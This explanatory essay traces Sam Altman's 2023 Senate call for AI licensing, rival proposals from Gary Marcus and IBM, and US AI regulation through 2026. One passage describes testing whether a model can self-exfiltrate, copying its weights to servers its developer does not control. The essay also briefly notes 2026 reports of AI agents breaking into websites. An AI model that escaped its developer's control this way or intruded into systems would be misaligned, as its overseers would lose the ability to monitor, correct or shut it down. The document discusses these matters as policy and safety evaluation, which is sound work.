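# Sam Altman's 2023 Senate call for AI licensing and his 2025 opposition to government pre-approval

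## The May 2023 hearing and why senators were ready to regulate

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable artificial intelligence models. Under such a system, a developer would need a government permit to build or release a model, and the government could revoke that permit. On 8 May 2025 Altman told a different Senate committee that having to get approval before release would be "disastrous".

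The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the 2023 hearing, titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Blumenthal called it the first of a series meant to write the rules of AI, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The hearing lasted almost three hours and drew thirteen senators, four of whom were not on the subcommittee. Another Senate committee held a hearing that day on the government's use of AI. Gibson Dunn's *“Oversight of AI” and “Artificial Intelligence in Government” Hearings* summarised both and found general agreement that the federal government should regulate AI, but much less agreement about how.

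The timing explains much of the interest. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier, in November 2022, and GPT-4, its most advanced model, in March 2023. Hawley said the hearing could not have happened a year before, because the public had barely heard of the technology. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) mentioned that he had discussed AI with the president and vice president earlier that month.

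The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act, which sorts AI products by risk, while the United States had no general AI statute or national privacy law. O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules. Federal agencies had promised to use existing civil rights and consumer protection laws against harmful AI products.

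### The witnesses

Three people testified under oath, and each had something at stake. Altman ran the company with the best-known model, so a licensing requirement for the most capable models would apply to OpenAI before almost any other company.

Christina Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and chaired its AI ethics board. IBM sold AI to other businesses and had no consumer platform. She asked for rules on particular uses of AI, an approach IBM calls "precision regulation". Under such rules, the maker of a general-purpose model would not need a permit for the model itself.

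Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had founded AI companies but was better known for criticising systems like OpenAI's as unreliable. He wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines. He told the senators that he had mostly stopped writing about technical questions in February 2023 and turned to policy. He did so because of Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which Microsoft kept on the market even after it had advised a journalist to get a divorce.

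### OpenAI as Altman described it

Altman argued in part that OpenAI was not an ordinary company. In his written testimony, he said that a nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit business. Binding legal commitments capped what investors and employees could earn, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Most directors were independent, and the independent directors held no shares. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment that January, after earlier ones in 2019 and 2021, but it had no board seat and, Altman wrote, no control. The nonprofit also kept the right to govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most of what people can.

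Marcus disagreed. He read the senators OpenAI's original mission statement, which promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said that seven years later the company was largely beholden to Microsoft. He did not question Altman's motives, and said that sitting beside him he could see Altman was sincere about the dangers. But he worried that someone else could buy such a company and do what they liked with it, whatever its founder's values were.

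Senators still seem to have found the structure reassuring. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, called Altman "a bit of a unicorn" and asked him to explain the nonprofit for the record. Booker also asked whether OpenAI would ever sell advertising, and Altman said he preferred subscriptions but "wouldn't say never". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked whether Altman made a lot of money. Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI", to which Kennedy replied that he needed a lawyer or an agent.

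In May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman confirmed that he held an indirect interest in the company through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he had once run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman had misled the Senate, as Tech Brew's *Altman’s day in court* recounted, and Altman's lawyers complained in a filing about "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". Altman has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake, and his 2023 answer to the Senate is consistent with that. But the answer left out his indirect interest, and his apparent lack of a financial stake had made his request for regulation look disinterested.

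### Section 230 and the regret over social media

Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording that sounded like him reading a statement about technology outpacing regulation. ChatGPT had written the words, and software trained on his floor speeches had produced the voice. He said it was funny until he wondered what would have happened if the same tools had produced an endorsement of Vladimir Putin or of Ukraine's surrender.

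Other senators had run their own experiments. Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the tweet sent voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had asked for a song in the style of Garth Brooks and wanted to know who would pay Brooks. Blumenthal worried most about jobs. The senators had something concrete to be angry about because these complaints concerned products people could already use.

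But senators kept returning to social media. Blumenthal said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation not to repeat this with AI. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said Congress must not be as late again. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said the committee had just unanimously passed four bills on the online abuse of children after almost two decades of delay. When Durbin said he was not sure he was happy with how online platforms had turned out, Altman said, "Me, either."

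Senators used Section 230, a provision of a 1996 federal law, as shorthand for this failure. It generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. If someone posts a lie about you, you can sue that person but usually not the site. The aim was to let a young internet grow. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared the site to the owner of a billboard on which someone else has posted a slander. He then described a mother who reports three times that bullies are using an app to torment her child, gets no reply, loses the child to suicide and cannot sue. He asked the witnesses whether they wanted that to happen again, and none of them did.

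It was unclear whether Section 230 covers chatbots. Marcus distinguished social networks, which pass on what users write, from ChatGPT, which composes the text itself. Altman said OpenAI was not claiming the protection and that Section 230 was probably the wrong framework. Marcus later warned that nobody had settled the question.

Altman also pushed back on the comparison. He told Klobuchar that ChatGPT is a "single-player experience" in which one person makes a draft and can check or change it, and that a false draft does damage only when it spreads through social media or some other channel. This is a fair point about how misinformation spreads, but it doesn't apply well to someone who takes bad medical advice from a chatbot in private.

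The history of Section 230 is a good argument for acting early and against giving a new industry immunity from lawsuits, but it is a weaker argument for licensing, which leaves a gap in the senators' reasoning. Congress could avoid the old mistake by making sure that people can sue AI companies, which is roughly what Hawley later proposed.

### Companies asking for rules

Durbin called the hearing historic and said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". When he asked Montgomery what had changed, she said nothing had for IBM, which had been calling for precision regulation for years. IBM and OpenAI were also asking for different things, a difference Durbin's summary left out.

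The hearing was friendly. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023), an Associated Press story, contrasted the senators' polite questions with the grillings that social media executives had received. It attributed the difference partly to senators of both parties wanting Altman's help with problems that had not happened yet. Altman had also built goodwill beforehand. O'Brien reported that he dined with dozens of lawmakers the night before and that several came away impressed.

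Some senators were wary. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might eagerly regulate it badly. Blumenthal said he had heard plenty of industries declare themselves "all in favor of rules, but not those rules", although he thought these witnesses were sincere. He also warned that even if Congress created ten new agencies, the companies' scientists would outmaneuver them if the agencies lacked money and expertise.

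The senators and Altman sometimes feared different things. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested he might have been thinking of jobs. Marcus said that jobs were surely not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not yet said what was. When pressed, Altman said only that the technology could "go quite wrong" and cause significant harm to the world. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and former White House official, told the Associated Press that such fears were unfounded and drew attention away from discrimination and deception that were already happening. He had a point about the hearing, because the harms senators could demonstrate mostly did not come from the systems Altman wanted to license.

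### The pause letter

Two months earlier, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute had published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter whose signers wanted AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers argued that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies and could do it again. Hawley described the letter as a call to halt any further AI development and asked the witnesses whether they agreed.

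Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him. He said about 27,000 people had signed by then and that it concerned only systems like a future GPT-5. He had taken it "spiritually, not literally". He wanted a pause on deployment, with no company releasing a system to something like 100 million people until it had a good safety case, a documented argument, open to outside review, that the system is safe enough to release.

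Altman thought the letter took the wrong approach. He asked whether another six months would follow when the first six ran out. He wanted audits and safety standards that a model must pass instead of "a calendar-clock pause", but he expected that OpenAI would someday find something it did not understand and have to stop. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so it was apparently going to do much of what the signers wanted while disagreeing with their reasons. He spoke of standards to pass "before training", and if he meant this literally, he wanted the check earlier than Marcus did. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush version published that day, ran Altman's reply into Hawley's question, so the senator appears to be defending OpenAI's schedule. The Senate Judiciary Committee corrected this in its printed record.

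Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical and preferred to spend the time on ethics and safety protocols. Blumenthal said that foreign rivals would not wait. Booker said that nobody was pausing, because no one had the power to make them pause. Marcus agreed and said he had signed the letter calling for a pause mainly to draw attention to the problem.

### Licensing, registration, testing, audits and liability

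With a pause ruled out, the senators' remaining options were more familiar, and speakers often moved between them in a single answer.

A licence is permission you must get before doing something, such as driving a car, and can later lose. Graham's example was a nuclear power plant, which nobody can build without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval. Licensing is one form of pre-approval, which means any rule that requires a government body's consent before a developer releases a model.

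Registration would require much less of developers than licensing. They would have to tell the government which models they had built, but they wouldn't need its approval to continue.

Blumenthal wanted AI companies to test their systems and disclose the risks, perhaps with something like a nutrition label. Testing measures what a system does, as a crash test does for a car. A bad result keeps a product off the market only if another rule sets a passing standard.

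An independent audit is done by people outside the company. OpenAI had tried a limited version of this. Altman wrote that before releasing GPT-4, the company had the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, run a preliminary evaluation of whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. No law required OpenAI to do this.

Liability applies after harm has been done. Graham said that if a ladder breaks under you, you can sue the people who made it. Hawley preferred this approach because he thought federal agencies usually come to be controlled by the industries they regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, and proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to go to court. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't already sue. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits available but thought they were too slow, since a case can take a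 decade. He also thought they were a poor fit for some harms, such as a foreign actor putting out billions of pieces of misinformation. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit changes behaviour long before a verdict. That is true of a company with a lot to lose, but a court can't easily repair the kind of catastrophe Altman said he feared.

Altman was inconsistent about which kind of regulation he wanted. In writing, he had suggested "licensing or registration requirements", but at the hearing he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. Unlike registration, licensing makes a company wait for approval before it can release a model.

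## How Altman's licence would have worked, and what Marcus and IBM proposed instead

In his prepared testimony, Altman proposed licensing or registration, which would have let Congress pick the lighter of the two. Five weeks after the hearing, he more or less settled the choice by asking for both. In *Questions for the Record*, his written replies to senators dated 22 June, Altman (2023) supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. He never set out the whole scheme in one place. Its parts come from his testimony, his answers to individual senators and a company blog post.

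### The agency, the tests and the auditors

Altman described his licensing proposal most fully in his answer to Kennedy, who had asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, deliberately or by accident, and to name two or three rules they would impose. Altman gave three, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Safety standards would include specific tests that a model must pass before release. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would then audit the model against those standards.

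His example of a test was whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild". A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs it. A model with this ability could copy the file out of its developer's computers and run it on a machine the developer doesn't control. A tester might give the model internet access and money to rent a server, then see how much of this it can do. The test suits a licensing law fairly well because everyone can agree on what counts as failing.

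Other tests were much vaguer. Kennedy asked afterwards for a specific list of tests a model has to pass before release, and Altman instead described OpenAI's decision process. For some risks, the company set a number, such as a percentage of refusals in a category. For others, it waited until its understanding of the risk had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. On dangerous capabilities, he enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, the safety report OpenAI had published with that model.

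It is hard to see how an auditor would check convergence, as they could a percentage, or how a company could appeal against a refusal based on it. At the hearing Altman had said that auditors would look at "percentages of performance on question X or Y". In June OpenAI did not have a complete set of such numbers for its own use. Altman openly acknowledged this, writing that the leading laboratories were still developing standard evaluations. Congress would therefore have created a licence before anyone had written the tests a company would have to pass to get one.

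In his prepared testimony, Altman proposed that the government bring together a broad range of experts and organisations to write the standards and update them regularly. This would keep the rules current, but AI companies would presumably be among those organisations, which is one source of the later objection about regulatory capture. He also didn't say who would choose or pay the auditors.

Graham asked whether the threat of losing a licence, and so being "taken out of business", would give companies a reason to behave. Altman replied, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do." Neither discussed the grounds for withdrawing a licence, a right of appeal or what would happen to a model already in use. OpenAI could switch off its most powerful models because only it and Microsoft held the weights, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't switch off the copies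 other people have downloaded.

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, returned to Graham's comparison with nuclear power, saying that nobody builds a reactor without a licence and that AI should be the same. Altman called it "a great analogy". The analogy works well for the seriousness of the risk and the power to shut something down, but less well for timing. Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from its design before it is built, whereas nobody could have worked out from the plans for GPT-4 everything it would be able to do. Because Altman wanted the licence to cover development as well as release, the agency would sometimes have to decide on a model before knowing what it could do.

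### Which models would need a licence

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any law would have to define what it regulated and asked Altman to "take a stab at it". Altman said the easiest definition would be a compute threshold, set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

A developer can estimate this number before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from), and then by six. For 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 4.8 × 10^25 operations. A regulator could check the figure against the developer's chips and electricity use without testing the model.

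The compute used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its danger, which depends on what the model can do. Altman told Ossoff that the threshold would have to change and would move down "as we discover more efficient algorithms". Suppose better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given capability by two-thirds each year. A threshold of 10^26 operations would then have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two to keep covering models of the same capability.

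President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Congress had set a licensing threshold at the same level, developers could have used better algorithms to build increasingly capable models without crossing it.

The adjustable threshold Altman described would avoid this problem. But he didn't mention that each time it was lowered, more developers would need a licence, including some of the small ones he wanted to exempt.

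Altman preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to define but more accurate. Congress would list capabilities, and any model that had them would need a licence. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he offered to follow up later, then gave two "in the spirit of just opining": a model that can change what people believe or do by persuading or manipulating them, and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

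A persuasion threshold needs a specified degree, because existing models could already persuade people to some extent. Altman had told Hawley earlier that this was one of his areas of greatest concern, with an election coming the next year. But when Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a vast technology, he replied that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" and that he was thinking of the approach to AGI, which might take a long time. The two answers are consistent only if the persuasion threshold is well above what GPT-4 could do, and Altman didn't say where he would set it.

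In June Altman offered another definition, under which the licence would apply to future models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". The threshold would rise automatically as companies showed that more models were safe, but someone would have to decide what counts as showing that a model is safe. Altman gave no compute figure and listed "precisely how to define such models" among the open questions.

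Any capability threshold is circular, since someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs a licence, and by then the developer has built it. OpenAI's own practice suggests a way round this. Altman wrote that a safety board gave extra review to models likely to have significantly greater and more novel capabilities, often because of their compute or technical parameters. In effect, OpenAI used compute to help decide which models to review closely, and evaluations to decide what to do about them. Altman didn't propose this combination to the Senate, but it is probably the most workable form of his licence.

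Altman was more consistent about whom to spare, telling both Ossoff and Welch that the law should not hold back startups, open-source projects or independent researchers working at a smaller scale. He told Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, though he also warned against slowing American companies so much that China moved ahead. He said smaller developers would still have to "comply with things" because a small model can do great harm, but he didn't specify the requirements.

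The exemption rested on Altman's prediction to Booker that only a few companies would be able to afford the most advanced models. He said that having fewer companies made oversight easier, and for that reason he asked for "incredible scrutiny" of OpenAI and its competitors, according to Hendrix's transcript.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Durbin worried that an American agency could do nothing about models from abroad. Altman agreed that the system had to be global, although he wanted the United States to act first. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent, which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. He admitted that the idea "sounds naive". His main argument was that advanced models need scarce chips, and American influence over the companies and the supply chain might push other countries to accept common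 standards. When Graham said that no such plan would work without dealing with China, Altman replied that the controls needn't come from a world organisation, as long as they had global effect.

He gave more detail six days after the hearing in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. By superintelligence they meant AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought an international authority would eventually have to oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test systems against safety standards and restrict how widely companies deployed them. It would have more power than the IAEA, which inspects and reports while national regulators license reactors.

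OpenAI suggested introducing the regime in stages. Companies would first adopt parts of it voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into force. Tracking compute and energy use would help inspectors find relevant projects. The authority would focus on existential risk, meaning the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, and would leave matters such as what an AI may say to each country.

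Parts of the post were in tension with Altman's testimony. The post suggested an agreement to limit how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year, although Altman had just told Hawley that a calendar-based pause was the wrong approach. Like a pause, such a limit would hold back a company even if its model had passed every test. The post also opposed "burdensome mechanisms" such as licences and audits for models below the threshold. At the hearing, Altman had told Blumenthal that independent audits were very important for scorecards on the accuracy of models, including models already in use. His June replies to senators didn't mention an international licensing authority.

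Marcus wanted an international agency too, and had argued for one in *The Economist*, but he told Durbin that how to give such a body its authority was "over my pay grade". He also suggested something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but for AI safety. Unlike the IAEA, which checks compliance, CERN does research. Marcus thought companies would support global rules because otherwise they might have to train some 190 versions of an expensive model, one for each country. This is probably an exaggeration, since developers can often adjust a trained model to local rules without starting again.

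### Marcus's safety case

Marcus accepted the idea of a licence, but he told Hirono that AI developers should first have to make a safety case, as drug makers do, and that scientifically qualified outsiders should review it. Before a medicine goes on sale in the United States, its maker has to run trials and persuade the FDA that the benefits outweigh the risks.

A model with a new and harmful ability that nobody had thought to test for could pass every test on a fixed list like Altman's. A safety case requires the developer to explain why its evidence is good enough, and reviewers can count a gap in that evidence against the developer. But the reviewers need a lot of discretion. A drug trial usually measures how well a drug treats a particular condition, while a chatbot has thousands of uses, and it isn't obvious how to add up all their benefits.

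Marcus's example was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gave a model access to the internet and to source code. Outsiders built it a few weeks after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT. Marcus wanted an external agency to ask about cybersecurity before anyone released such a product. But prior review would have been limited here, because a reviewer of the plugins would have had to guess what other people would make with them.

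Marcus seems to have seen this problem, because his second proposal to Kennedy was a "nimble monitoring agency" that would follow products after release and could recall them. His third was public money for research into safer AI, including systems that can reason about their own behaviour. He didn't want all the funding to go into making existing models bigger.

The number of users would have triggered Marcus's review, and he again gave Kennedy the figure of 100 million. He later said a company could deploy to a million or ten million people first and might find the problems sooner. Unlike Altman's licence, this rule could have applied to the popular chatbots of 2023. It dealt with the harms that worried Marcus most at the time, such as misinformation and bad medical advice, which get worse as more people use a product.

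Marcus thought the agency should probably be a cabinet-level organisation. He told Durbin that the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission could each deal with some of the risks, but that there were too many risks and too much technical information to leave the work to separate agencies. A new cabinet department isn't an obvious way to get a nimble regulator, and Marcus said several times that he was no expert on designing agencies.

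### IBM's rules for uses

Montgomery saw AI as a tool and thought the rules should depend on how people use it. A company might use the same language model to write advertisements and to screen job applicants, and only the screening would need strict rules.

IBM's precision regulation had four parts. Congress would put the strongest rules on the riskiest uses and define those uses clearly in advance. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system and to reach a human instead. For high-risk uses, companies would have to carry out impact assessments, testing their systems for bias and other effects on the public, and attest that they had done so. When Senator Kennedy pressed IBM's Christina Montgomery for specific rules, she added disclosure of training data and pointed to the EU's draft AI Act, which would ban some uses altogether.

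Under Montgomery's plan, existing agencies would do most of the enforcing. She noted that a company is already responsible if it discriminates in lending because it relied too heavily on an AI tool. She didn't want to delay action on present harms while Congress built something new. This is an advantage over Altman's plan, which left out most of the harms that senators had demonstrated. But she agreed with Coons when he objected that the agencies her plan depended on lacked money and legal powers.

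Graham was Montgomery's toughest questioner. Altman and Marcus had just told him they supported a new agency, and she said she "would have some nuances". When he asked whether an agency should regulate the technology, she said, "I don't think so." He then asked whether anyone should need a licence to produce one of these tools, and she answered, "some of them, potentially, yes". Graham said he couldn't understand how she could do without an agency for "the most transformative technology maybe ever". He interrupted so often that she never explained which tools she meant. She was returning to the need to define risks, so she may have meant a licence for certain dangerous uses.

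Booker got further with a friendlier approach. He pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars and asked whether Montgomery could imagine a need for a nimble agency for AI as well. "Oh, absolutely. Yes," she said. When he asked her to encourage Congress to create one, she said Congress should have the skills and resources to "impose regulatory requirements on the uses of the technology", and ended with another yes. She had conceded that a new agency might be needed, but still wanted regulation to apply to the uses of AI.

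Hirono made the best objection to IBM's approach. The same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she didn't see how regulators could separate the two with a rule about uses. Criminals won't fill in impact assessments, and the maker of a general-purpose model often doesn't know what a customer will do with it.

### One model under the three schemes

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose assistant with 5 × 10^25 operations, and the assistant can help a user design a pathogen.

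If Altman's compute threshold were set at 10^26, the developer would not need a licence, because that is twice the model's training compute. If the agency had already lowered the threshold to 3.3 × 10^25, the developer would need one. Under his capability threshold, the amount of compute wouldn't matter, because help with biological agents was one of his examples. The agency could refuse a licence until the developer had removed or blocked that ability and outside auditors had confirmed it. But if small developers have no duty to test for the ability, the agency may learn about it only after release.

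Marcus's scheme works well if the developer plans a mass launch. Reviewers with a background in biology would ask about pathogens, and the developer would struggle to argue that the benefits outweighed the harm. But if the developer starts with a million users, his proposal, read literally, would require no review beforehand, and a single user could make a pathogen. His agency could order a recall, which would work for a model on the company's own servers but do little about copies people had already downloaded.

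Under IBM's scheme, the developer probably wouldn't need a permit for the model itself. Congress could ban the use of AI to design biological weapons, and a drug company that used the model to study viruses might have to file an impact assessment. Neither rule would stop someone who meant to break the law from getting access to the assistant. Montgomery's "potentially, yes" might have covered such a model, but she didn't get the chance to say.

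IBM's approach would work better for a different model. Suppose a small company uses 10^23 operations to train a program that sorts job applications, and the program marks down women. IBM's rules would require the company to test for that bias before using the program. The program would probably have too few users to need Marcus's review, and Altman's licence would not apply to it.

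## What became of the licensing idea in law and in argument

Congress never created the licence Altman asked for. Within four months of the hearing, the two senators who had led it put a licence at the top of their plan for AI law. But the main American rules that took effect afterwards required developers to report or disclose information and let them release models without permission.

The hearing won the idea some support. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as backers of a new federal AI agency. It is unclear how much of this support was due to Altman. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had already announced in April that he was working on AI legislation. Two days after the hearing, Welch and Michael Bennet of Colorado reintroduced an older bill to create an independent digital regulator. Other people were also suggesting licences, including the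 executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, who told a House committee in June that the country might need a new body "to license AI software".

### The 2023 framework

The best evidence that the hearing had an influence is the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in early September 2023. Its first proposal was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. The regime would have covered more than Altman wanted. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) quoted wording that named GPT-4 as an example, although Altman had told Hirono that licensing was not for what existing models could do. The framework also covered models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition, which is closer to Montgomery's approach.

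Descriptions of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework differed on how strict it was. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) described a duty to register with the oversight body, along with a right for private citizens to sue, which Hawley had wanted at the hearing. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, described a licensing regime with compulsory risk management and audits. As a statement of principles, the framework could leave open whether the oversight body could refuse applicants, but a bill would have had to settle this. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Two years later, the two senators introduced a bill on testing advanced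 models, but it didn't include a licensing requirement.

### Reporting and testing without a licence

President Biden acted first, with an executive order on 30 October 2023. It covered developers who used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. They had to tell the government how they were protecting the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. This was a form of registration, since officials could not refuse a model. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry, and he had no comparable law for licensing AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

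In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and give the department code, training data or weights on request. Developers who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

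Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met safety criteria, but the bill's text requires developers to take part in the tests without setting a pass mark. A developer whose model did badly would get a formal report on the risks and could still release it. The department could probably delay a release by asking for more material, but it couldn't block it because of poor test results.

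The bill also handles the compute threshold badly. Altman had said the threshold would need to fall as algorithms improved. Under the bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. If algorithms improved as quickly as in the earlier example, Congress would have to approve a new definition every year.

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including standards, certification and "licensing requirements". The programme would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. This sequence of testing before licensing makes more sense than Altman's, because the government would test models for a year before recommending licensing.

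The states chose to require disclosure. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. Even with the ban, developers would have made the first judgement about the risk and could have released a model without waiting for the state's consent.

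### The federal proposals of 2026

In 2026 the White House seemed for a while to be moving towards Marcus's idea. Some officials compared a planned system for reviewing models to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But the order Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary review and ruled out any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of access before a developer shared a model with trusted partners, and the final order cut this to 30.

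The order does use a capability threshold, which Altman had preferred to a compute threshold. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials would run classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished the details in August but hadn't published them as of 10 September. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what the companies had been asked to do.

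Two days after Trump signed the order, House members released a bipartisan bill, which Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) described as 269 pages long. The bill would require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours.

Pressure on Congress grew in September, after AI agents broke into public websites and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about their companies' products. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their 2025 bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November election, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

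The closest thing to Altman's licence came from Senate negotiations between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes and let the government block the release of an unsafe model. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, a right Altman had never discussed.

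A power to block releases is weaker than a licensing requirement because the developer can release a model unless officials notice a problem and act in time. Under licensing, the developer has to wait for the agency's approval. An understaffed agency would therefore hold up too many models if it issued licences and stop too few if it could only block them.

The negotiators published no text. By 29 September their talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). That day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. It would have created an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and given the board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release. Cruz's objection blocked it. He thought the bill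 gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles for a law with federal safety standards, continuous testing and independent audits. These resemble two of the three rules Altman had given Kennedy but omit the third, a licence. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) noted that there was no bill text and that the penalties were undecided. A coalition of advocacy groups had also set its minimum lower than a licence. Its September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked for binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. Its signers included the Future of Life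 Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter.

### Would a licence protect the big companies?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Marcus warned at the 2023 hearing that heavy burdens could "keep out the little players", because only large companies could meet them. Altman proposed exempting small developers to avoid this.

The exemption works for a university laboratory or a startup well behind the frontier. It does much less for a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, because that company would need a licence at about the time its model became good enough to compete. The delay might hurt it more than the fees, because OpenAI could go on selling models that already had licences while the agency considered the application, and the newcomer might have nothing to sell. A fixed deadline for decisions, along the lines of Warner's 45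 days, would help.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing would concentrate the industry. They considered concentration a safety problem because if thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw can affect all of them. They also doubted that a licence could keep dangerous models from people who wanted them, because the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. They preferred to strengthen the likely targets of attacks.

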